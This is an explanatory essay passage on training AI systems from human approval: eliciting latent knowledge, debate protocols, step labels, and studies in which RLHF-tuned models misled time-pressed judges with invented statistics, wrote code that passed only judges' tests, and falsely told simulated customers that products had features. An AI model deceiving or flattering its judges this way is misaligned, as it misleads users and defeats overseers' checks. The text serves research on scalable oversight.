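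Perfect learning is hard to achieve. People rarely say the same sentence twice in a row, so a model can predict text well while estimating the right-hand side of the equation badly. By the paper's estimate, a system that only counted texts would need about ten billion sentences to handle four-word sentences, which is about as much as GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much. The test did work better than chance in a tiny artificial language with simulated speakers. According to a later erratum, the equation can also hold approximately when y almost contradicts x, so the test can mistake a near-contradiction for an entailment.

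Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that crowd workers had built and labelled. The scores separated entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and models that predicted text better usually did better on the test. But the relationship was the reverse of the one in the theory, which holds that an entailed sentence should be unusually unlikely to come next. In these models it was unusually likely. The original direction worked better only for some constructions, such as sentences built with "and" and "or".

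The probable reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles suggest. The researchers searched six collections of text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. They found such sentences at rates of about 0.2 to 1.9 per cent, whereas speakers who always avoided redundancy should produce at most a few in 100,000. One restaurant reviewer complains that his beer contained a lemon, then adds that it was a lemon and not an orange. Other writers repeat themselves to sum up a review or state the conclusion of an argument. The researchers could not rule out that the models had estimated the probabilities badly.

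Judges' ratings probably contain traces of logic too, but a learner needs a correct theory of the judges to interpret them. In this case, a respectable theory of speakers predicted the effect in the wrong direction. The researchers could detect the error because they had pairs labeled with the right answers. Without such pairs, a learner would have kept treating entailments as non-entailments.

### What is so and what the judge would believe

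Suppose a system does have an accurate internal picture of the bridge, perhaps because it also receives readings from strain gauges. Its developers still have to get it to report what the picture contains. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. The developers might train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about the bridge. They would ask it questions whose answers they are confident they know, and reward it for giving those answers.

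At least two different reporters could do well in training. One, the translator, puts the system's picture of the bridge into words. The other, the imitator, works out what a judge would believe after seeing the photographs and inspection notes, and says that. They give the same answer wherever the judge's belief is correct. But if a girder has cracked under fresh paint, the translator reports the crack and the imitator says that the bridge is safe. If the training questions leave out all such cases, both reporters fit the data equally well. If they include some and the judge has labelled them wrongly, the imitator fits the data better.

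The developers could also penalise slow reporters, in the hope that imitating a person takes more computation than looking up a fact. But if the system represents the bridge very differently from how a person does, translating that representation into human terms could take even longer than imitating the person. Or they could give the judge better instruments. The reporters would then differ in fewer cases, but some will remain as long as anything can still fool her.

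"What is so" seems clear enough to aim at, even though a question can have more than one good answer. Christiano has used the example of a system that reports "No one entered the data centre" after an intruder got in and altered the surveillance records. A critic pointed out that the same sentence could be a reasonable answer if the only visitor was an authorised engineer, since "no one" in a conversation about security often means "no one who shouldn't have". But no reasonable reading makes it a good answer when an intruder got in. Christiano accepts that nobody has a precise general definition of an honest answer, but he seems right that answering honestly clearly differs from saying what a person would say, since people can be mistaken or manipulated.

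The imitator predicts what the judge would accept. Developers who want the truth consider this a failure of training, but it is exactly what a pure approval model is supposed to do.

### Modelling what the judges believe

If mistaken beliefs distort feedback, a system could try to model those beliefs and correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes how this might work, using the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If a judge rated the hand highly because she believed it was holding a ball, her rating is good evidence that she values holding the ball, but poor evidence that she values a hand placed in front of one. The system should therefore credit the rating to the behaviour she believed she saw.

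In one model, a judge cares about certain features of a situation and gives each one a value. The situation's real worth to her is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how far the feature is present. Her rating is the same sum, but with each value multiplied by how far she *believes* the feature to be present. If the system knows what she believes, it can try to infer the values from her ratings.

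Suppose a judge gives a value of 5 to a bridge's soundness and 1 to fresh paint, and believes every freshly painted bridge is sound and every peeling one is unsound. She will rate painted bridges 6 and peeling ones 0. From these ratings, the system can learn that the two values add up to 6, but not what each one is, so it can't tell how much she would value a sound bridge with peeling paint. If an X-ray convinces her that a peeling bridge is sound, she will rate it 5, and the system can then work out both values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs about the things she is shown vary enough to cover, in a precise mathematical sense, the combinations of features that can occur.

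A system could apply the method exactly only if it had information on which features matter to the judge, how far each is actually present, and how far she believes it to be present. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a list of the features people care about. They show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent everything the true model could, and they suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models. The paper is theoretical, and this suggestion is preliminary.

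The method can infer what the judge wants, but it has to be given the facts. It can show that she would withdraw her high rating of a painted bridge if she knew the bridge was cracked, but the system must already have learned about the crack in some other way.

### Approval as fallible evidence

Demski wants to go further and leave the meaning of approval itself open. His main example in *Learning Normativity* is language. Children learn correct English from people who make slips and typos, and they often learn it well enough to notice those errors. Nearly everyone learns correct usage, even though no text, rulebook or judge is always right about it. Demski would like machines to treat approval the same way, as useful evidence that may be wrong.

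He mentions virtual evidence, in which a piece of feedback multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a factor reflecting the feedback's strength, instead of setting the probability directly. Using the table of approval rates, one judge's approval multiplies the odds that an appealing claim is true by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. For an unappealing claim, the factor is 0.6/0.2, or 3. If each claim starts with an even chance of being true, approval raises the probability to about 56 per cent for the appealing claim and 75 per cent for the unappealing one. A system that used the table would therefore learn more from approval of unappealing claims, and it could still revise its estimates in light of later evidence.

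Demski wants the system to learn the table as well. It might discover that his feedback gets worse just before lunch, or that people use "weird" sometimes to mean unusual and sometimes to mean bad. This makes training hard to set up, because training normally needs a fixed measure of success, and any fixed measure would assume one interpretation of the feedback. The system could learn how to interpret feedback, but then it would need a standard for learning that, and so on. Demski proposes a single learner that handles all these levels together and applies what it learns at one level to the others.

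He revised the proposal in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, which also describes a conflict between two of the proposal's aims. People should always be able to correct the system, but the system should also be free to reinterpret what they say, which means it can decide that "no" meant "yes". His compromise is for the system to take feedback literally at the first stage and interpret it more cleverly later.

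He has doubts about this himself, because a half-trained system could disregard human feedback on exactly those subjects where it assigns a high probability to people being wrong. The design also relies on quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of fairly safe options. If one option in 100,000 is disastrous, choosing from the top 1 per cent raises the risk to at most one in 1,000. If the system then treats that top 1 per cent as its new set of safe options and repeats the process, the limit rises to one in ten, and a third round leaves no useful limit.

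A reader of Demski's posts suggested choosing between interpretations of a speaker's words by using his own statements about what he means. In the reader's example, a system has heard two remarks, which mean either "It's cold" and "My reports are always right", or "It's raining" and "My reports are right 60 per cent of the time". The system starts with the two interpretations equally likely, and with a 10 per cent probability that it is cold and 30 per cent that it is raining. The method raises the probability of the second interpretation to about 63 per cent, then to 72, and eventually to near certainty. This is because a claim to be right 60 per cent of the time fits better with the low probabilities the system gave to cold and rain, and because rain was more likely than cold from the start. The system's earlier beliefs about the world therefore affected how it interpreted the feedback.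 If those beliefs had been badly wrong, it could have settled on an interpretation that was just as consistent but mistaken.

### Whether a hidden truth variable is still approval

Several of these proposals add a hidden variable for truth to a model of approval. Whether such a model is still an approval model depends on what the variable is for.

A system that predicts the ratings in the table well may need to track truth and appeal separately, because both affect the ratings. There would then be some reason to say that it represents truth, even though its training target is still approval. If it used this representation only to predict approval, it would still choose the output with the highest predicted approval. Even if it were certain that a girder had cracked, it would output "The bridge is safe", with a predicted approval of 0.7, rather than the warning, at 0.6.

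A designer could instead make the system output whatever the hidden variable marks as most probably true, and the system would then give the warning. But it would no longer be a pure approval model, because approval would be evidence about the target instead of the target itself. The designer would also be assuming things the ratings can't establish, such as that most judges do better than chance, or that their errors are independent apart from influences she has measured.

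All learning from evidence needs assumptions, as a defender of the approval model could reply. A scientist who reads a thermometer assumes that it responds to temperature, but she can also test it in melting ice. To test judges in the same way, someone has to establish the truth of some claims without relying on the judges' approval, though a few claims may be enough. The agreement rates between Dina, Eva and Farid left only two possibilities, and a modest number of bridges that engineers had tested under load would show which one was correct. Checking some of the claims at 0.7 and 0.6 would likewise show which of those groups was true. After that, the judges' ratings of thousands of other bridges would be useful evidence, as long as the judges responded to those bridges as they had to the ones engineers tested.

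## Having people judge single steps and arguments

A judge who cannot tell whether a forty-page report on a bridge is right may still manage to check one multiplication in it. If judges approve only sound steps, and sound steps lead to a sound conclusion, their approval might support conclusions that none of them could assess as a whole. Researchers have tried this either by having two systems argue until they disagree only on a small point, or by paying people to label every step of a written solution.

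### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game in which two debaters compete to convince a human judge:

1. Both debaters, say Alice and Bob, see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
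4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may know nothing about passports, but each debater has a reason to mention whatever the other leaves out.

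Alice and Bob still work only for approval, because the judge's verdict is their only reward. But Bob can now win approval by exposing a false claim that the judge would otherwise have liked. This helps only if falsehoods are easier to expose than to defend. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

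They also proved a theorem about how much a judge could learn from ideal debaters. They modeled the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays practical as problems grow. Such a program can solve only fairly easy problems on its own, but it can handle harder ones, such as a huge sudoku, if someone gives it a proposed solution to check. By judging a debate of many turns between ideal debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A novice can't work that out herself, but she can find out by watching two perfect players and counting the score at the end.

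The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rules without mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, not as a prediction about people.

### Halving a disputed total

Irving and colleagues show how a debate could settle a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. The same method works for any long sum. Suppose a bridge has 1,024 steel parts that together weigh 512,000 kilograms, and Alice says they weigh 511,900. Bob disagrees. The judge has no time to weigh them all, so the debate goes as follows:

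1. Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. She says 256,300 kilograms for the first 512 parts and 255,600 for the rest. The judge checks that these add up to 511,900.
2. Since Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her subtotals must be wrong too. Bob, who knows the weights, contests the second half.
3. Alice splits her figure for those 512 parts into two subtotals of 256 parts each, and Bob again contests a wrong one.
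4. They continue with 128 parts, then 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. After ten halvings, Alice is committed to a wrong weight for a single part.
5. The judge puts that part on a scale, and Alice loses.

The judge has done ten additions and weighed one part instead of all 1,024. A list of about a million parts would take twenty halvings. If Alice's total had been right and she had given true subtotals throughout, Bob's objections would have led to a part that weighed what she said, and he would have lost. So if both know the weights, Alice does best to give the true total.

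This works only because the judge's last verdict depends on the part itself. If she decided by whether the figure sounded plausible, Alice could win with a plausible false one, and ten correct additions wouldn't help. The judge also has to be right about whichever part a liar would choose, not just about most parts. Suppose she reads the weights from stamps on the steel, and one stamp out of 1,024 is 100 kilograms too low. If Alice knows which one, she can tell the truth about every other part and put her whole error there. Bob can only lead the debate to that part, where the judge will side with Alice. The judge is right about 99.9 per cent of parts and still gets the total wrong.

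Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may show belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or learning which questions people can't judge. A majority vote won't help if most judges share the belief.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob also has to know which half to contest. Suppose he has weighed the whole bridge, so he knows Alice's total is wrong, but he can't weigh the parts separately. He has to guess at each halving. If only one of her weights is wrong, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Otherwise the judge will check a different part and find that Alice was right about it.

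In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that something similar happened when people debated physics questions. They had found ways to counter several other dishonest tactics. To stop debaters from making ambiguous statements and later choosing whichever meaning suited them, they devised a kind of cross-examination. The opponent may question a copy of the debater that was saved when the statement was made and doesn't know how the debate went afterwards. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake.

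Their standard illustration is a very large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, so it has no factors. His opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but she would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge for long, because it looks unlike an honest argument. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater picked a subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then argued from it and repeated the process. If the answer was wrong, about five of ten such subclaims would be false, and a debater can argue for almost anything from false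 premises.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater presents it and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. If the argument has 100 steps, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can use debate to check an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't change its conclusion. They think this leaves out much of what experts know. A bridge engineer may be rightly confident that a noise is harmless after hearing thousands of bridges, without being able to write out reasons that a layperson could check one by one.

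One reply is to require more of the argument in writing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can always win with a practical amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can take far too many steps, even when an AI system's own computation was short.

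### Betting on the weak point

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is instead of having to find the mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge, and the size of Bob's error determines the reward.

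Suppose Alice claims that the large number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob answers that exactly one does, but neither of them can tell which, so he gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks a range and bets that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her gain averages zero. Bob has rejected her conclusion without finding the factor.

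The same generosity towards Bob can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct proof of 100 steps, and Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally suspect. She can pick any step and show that it is right, but Bob gave it 99 per cent, so she gains only 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments with a property they call stability. An argument has stability ρ if

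P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, and that is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step could amount to certainty that one of them fails.

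If Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable argument, she can win. If she is wrong, Bob can avoid losing on average with not much more computing power than she has, whether or not her argument is stable. The method rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting incorrect ones. The authors corrected the main theorem in July 2026, after three of them found an error in the original definition of stability. Even in the corrected version, the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, the guarantee is 1/4,096, which could be a weak signal to learn from.

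Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Elizabeth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems right, because the result shows that debate is safe for a certain class of arguments, and an engineer's hunch or a long mathematical proof may fall outside it.

### What happened when people and machines judged

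Irving and colleagues ran the first test on images of handwritten digits. A small neural network acted as judge and saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, an honest player argued for the right digit, a liar committed in advance to a wrong one, and the two took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won about 88.9 per cent of the time, even though the researchers gave the liar the win if any of the nine wrong digits would have won. When the liar didn't have to commit in advance, the honest player won 74.4 per cent of the time. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the pixels the judge saw were always accurate.

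Later experiments used text. Most of those from 2023 and 2024 used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in them that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard datasets. Studies with human judges are more relevant to human approval, especially if they compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed.

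*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. After a debate, their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. After a consultancy, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. When the consultant took the side a judge already favoured, accuracy hardly changed, and among people with mainstream views it fell slightly. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. A system that seeks one person's approval with no opponent is in the consultant's position.

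The gains were less secure in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In one of its debate experiments, human judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another it rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, and the final figure was not reliably better than chance. Consultancy again gave no improvement (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). Groups of people who deliberated together improved from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, although this gain was not significant after statistical correction. Some of the improvement after debate may therefore come from just talking the question over. Encouragingly, judges who felt very sure after a debate were right more often than the others.

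The finding about weaker AI judges matters because people's time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected developers to let a reward model judge most debates. Debaters trained against such a model will learn to persuade a judge that may not correct its own mistakes as people do.

Presentation could also sway a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) has a language model write speeches from a fixed set of evidence and conclusions, with separate instructions for how to connect them, so that a speech's appeal can vary without its facts changing.

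These studies mostly asked whether watching a debate helps a judge. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, instead tried to train systems on the prover-estimator game. They used small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages, and two larger AI models gave the final verdicts. The training achieved very little. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to one half.

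Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They add that the result does not refute the theory, and their evidence fits a simpler explanation. The prover hardly changed, so it never learned to respond to the incentives, and models that can't yet break a claim into relevant parts are a poor test of a game that requires it. They also kept the debates shallow and did not test for obfuscated arguments. The study does establish that a proof about ideal players can't substitute for a working training method.

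### Labels for single steps

In a debate, the judge examines only the step in dispute, but researchers have also had people check mathematical solutions one step at a time. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that a language model had written to 12,000 problems. One solution goes from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14, which a labeler can confirm without knowing how to solve the whole problem. Labelers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first mistake.

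The researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels. It scores a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and a single step with a low probability makes the whole score low. This is closer to logic than rating the answer as a whole, where a pleasant conclusion could make up for a gap in the argument.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared a reward model trained on human judgments of each step in a solution with one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Each model picked the best of many attempts at the same problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, well ahead of the other model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 for the model trained on final answers and 61.3 for taking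 the most common answer. Because the two models had learned from different sets of solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with small models and identical data, using their best step-level model in place of human labelers, and training on steps again gave better results.

Final answers were a worse signal partly because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and others in 2022 found that step labels and final-answer labels gave similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because of scale, since their own results also show little advantage for step labels when there are few of them.

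This is good evidence that people's verdicts on steps can teach a system to recognise sound mathematics. It is weaker evidence about approval as such, because truth entered the process in several places:

- The researchers told the labelers the correct final answer to each problem.
- They admitted only people who agreed with their own labels at least 75 per cent of the time on a set of test questions, and they went on checking afterwards.
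- They mostly chose solutions with a wrong final answer that their current reward model rated highly, so the labelers spent their time on its most convincing mistakes.

People judging a bridge would rarely have this much help. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not use its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, which would have rewarded steps that merely look correct.

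Later work has tried to reduce the human effort needed to label steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes two systems, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that partly automate the labeling, and confirms that such labels often reveal errors that can't be seen from the final answer. But some prominent reasoning models were trained without step labels. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a correctness reward based only on the final answer, so wrong reasoning that happened to end in a right answer received the same correctness reward as good reasoning.

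### Wrong steps and right answers

If sound steps are what make a reasoning model accurate, training it on unsound ones should do harm. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this on mazes. They trained small language models from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Some models learned only from solutions. Others also saw a trace of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had found each path, and learned to write such a trace before answering. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the trace of a different maze and its own correct solution. Each model learned from 500,000 mazes without loops. These are the percentages that they then solved:

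| Training data | New mazes of the same kind | Open, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3 | 11.7 |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did slightly better than the models trained on correct ones. Among models trained on a different type of maze, those trained on shuffled traces scored 89.1 per cent and those trained on correct traces scored 56.2 per cent. Writing something before the answer helped a great deal, even when it was about the wrong maze.

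Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reports the finding that replacing correct traces with wrong ones did not degrade performance. This was true when the researchers replaced all the traces in the training data. They did not alter a trained model's steps while it was solving a maze. Shuffling only a small share of the traces reduced accuracy, which recovered as the share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. *Beyond Semantics* also shows that a model trained on correct traces can reach a correct solution with an invalid trace. On the hardest mazes, which needed longer traces than any in training, only about half of the correct solutions came with a valid trace.

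Further training that rewarded correct solutions did not reliably make the steps valid. In one model that had been trained on correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In another model, which had started with mostly valid traces, that share rose slightly.

One explanation is that the written steps help in some way other than by stating reasons. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests that a model uses them to store the state of its computation, regardless of what they mean when read as English. Quanta describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. It also quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who dismisses some of the critical research as based on obsolete models and says that the company's current model reasons as a human would. The researchers Quanta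 interviewed agreed that negative results from smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones. The maze results come mainly from models with about 380 million parameters, although a larger pretrained model behaved in much the same way.

None of this weakens a sound proof. If the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true, whatever happened inside the system that wrote it. A lorry driver with a sound proof that the bridge is safe can rely on it even if the system reached the conclusion before finding the reasons. Debate has the same advantage, since the judge examines what Alice says about the last steel part, not how she came to say it.

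The maze experiments undermine the assumption that a system that writes approved steps must be using them to reach its answer. They don't show that having people approve steps fails, because nobody in those experiments rewarded valid steps. Rewarding valid steps would probably produce more of them, but a system could still settle on "The bridge is safe" because judges like that answer, and then write whatever steps they will accept.

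If a separate checker, such as a proof-checking program in mathematics, withheld any conclusion that the steps did not establish, the answer would depend on the steps. The inference would be real in that sense, though it would belong to the writer and checker together.

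## Experiments that train models on approval

Judges often like true answers, so a model trained to please them might learn to give true answers. Researchers can best test this by training two copies of the same model, one on approval and the other on correctness. Any difference between the copies then comes from the training signal and not from what the model had read beforehand. Researchers also need to collect fresh ratings of both copies' answers and check the answers against a measure of truth that the judges can't influence, such as an answer key. If approval rises but correctness doesn't, the model has found some way to please people other than being right.

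*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI safety tests, recommends separate scores for agreement, correctness and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). It also recommends varying the user's opinion while keeping the question the same. A model that tells an optimistic driver that a bridge is safe may be right, but if it also tells a pessimistic driver that the same bridge is unsafe, it is following the drivers' opinions.

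### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a design close to this one, on now-old models with about seven billion parameters. In the reading task, the model saw a long passage and a question with two possible answers, the right one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes from earlier readers, and had to pick one and argue for it. Several people working without a time limit had established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

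The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on ratings of similar answers and arguments from people who had no time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask questions and compare two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how their judges worked. Judges usually wrote two or three simple tests and relied heavily on the results, so a program was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward predicted a judge's verdict (correlation 0.59) almost as well as another judge's verdict did (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

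After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column below covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

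| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate (per cent) | Wrong outputs approved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the model misled hurried judges so often that they did worse than chance, even though the reward model had learned from people with no time limit. Judges with more time might have caught more of the errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

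After RLHF, the judges still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort. The model's wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments defended one option throughout and often supported it with invented evidence. In one case the model made up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing.

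The programs also became more tangled, so judges had to rely on their tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its mistake was easy to find.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training the same starting models with rewards for actual correctness, which meant giving the right answer in the reading task and passing every test in programming. On 160 of the original questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The rate at which judges approved wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards. A developer choosing between the two versions by approval would therefore have picked the less accurate one.

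On the reading task, part of the explanation is that the correctness reward ignored the model's arguments. The arguments remained unconvincing, and judges often chose "unsure", which didn't count as approval. On the programming task, both rewards checked correctness, but one check was much weaker. The weaker check stood in for approval because it resembled what the judges did, so the reading task is better evidence about approval.

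### A shop assistant that knows the answer

Wen and colleagues' results don't show whether the models "knew" their answers were wrong. This is easier to examine in a simulated shop, where researchers give the model the facts.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. In their main experiment, a model acts as a shop assistant with a list of the features of three products. The customer can see only the prices and asks for something in particular, such as a television with an OLED display. The researchers varied what the list said about that feature for the cheapest product. They then recorded how often Llama-3-8b, a small language model, claimed that the product had the feature:

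| What the list says | Before RLHF (per cent) | After RLHF (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Nozick's two conditions are that the model would say the product had the feature if it did, and would not say so if it didn't. By these figures, RLHF made the model meet the first condition more reliably but mostly stopped it from meeting the second. The gap between the first and last rows shrank from about 76 percentage points to 30, so a customer could learn much less from hearing "yes". Satisfaction nevertheless rose, and more than 80 per cent of the tuned model's responses got the top rating.

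The RLHF in this experiment used a language model's approval instead of human feedback. The tuned models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It gave its feedback at the end of the conversation, before finding out whether the purchase was any good. A human customer might have been harder or easier to fool.

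*Machine Bullshit* also proposes a "Bullshit Index", which compares what a model claims with what it internally believes. To estimate the belief, the researchers put the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it gives to "true". They then calculate

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's actual claims, coded as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".

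Suppose a model gives five bridges a 90 per cent chance of being safe and five others a 10 per cent chance. If it calls the first five safe and the others unsafe, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also calls four of the others safe, r falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that lied about all ten would have an r of −1 and an index of 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do.

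In the shop, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it believed, rather than confused about the products.

The index has several weaknesses as a measure of that commitment:

- The "belief" is another output of the model, obtained by a different question. RLHF could change how a model answers multiple-choice questions too.
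- The index is undefined for a model that calls every bridge safe, because a correlation needs claims of both kinds. The most thorough flatterer has no score.
- In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987, close to the maximum, which left no room to detect any worsening. These scenarios all contained bad news, so the models' beliefs may have varied too little to produce much correlation. The correlations printed beside the scores are also ten times too large to give them, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

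The table of claims doesn't depend on the index and is the stronger evidence. The same pattern appeared in Llama-2-7b, whose false claims about missing features rose from 18.8 to 70.9 per cent.

The researchers also counted "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF and did more damage to customers' decisions. A measure that only checked each sentence against the facts would miss it. On a broader set of advice scenarios outside the shop, RLHF increased paltering and three other misleading habits by only about 8 to 10 per cent each, so the damage was largest on the task the models had trained for.

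### When agreement beats accuracy

The shop shows that training on approval *can* weaken tracking, but it doesn't show when it will. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition. They start from a standard result about RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If tuning works perfectly, then

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(β × r)

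where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the tuning pushes towards high rewards.

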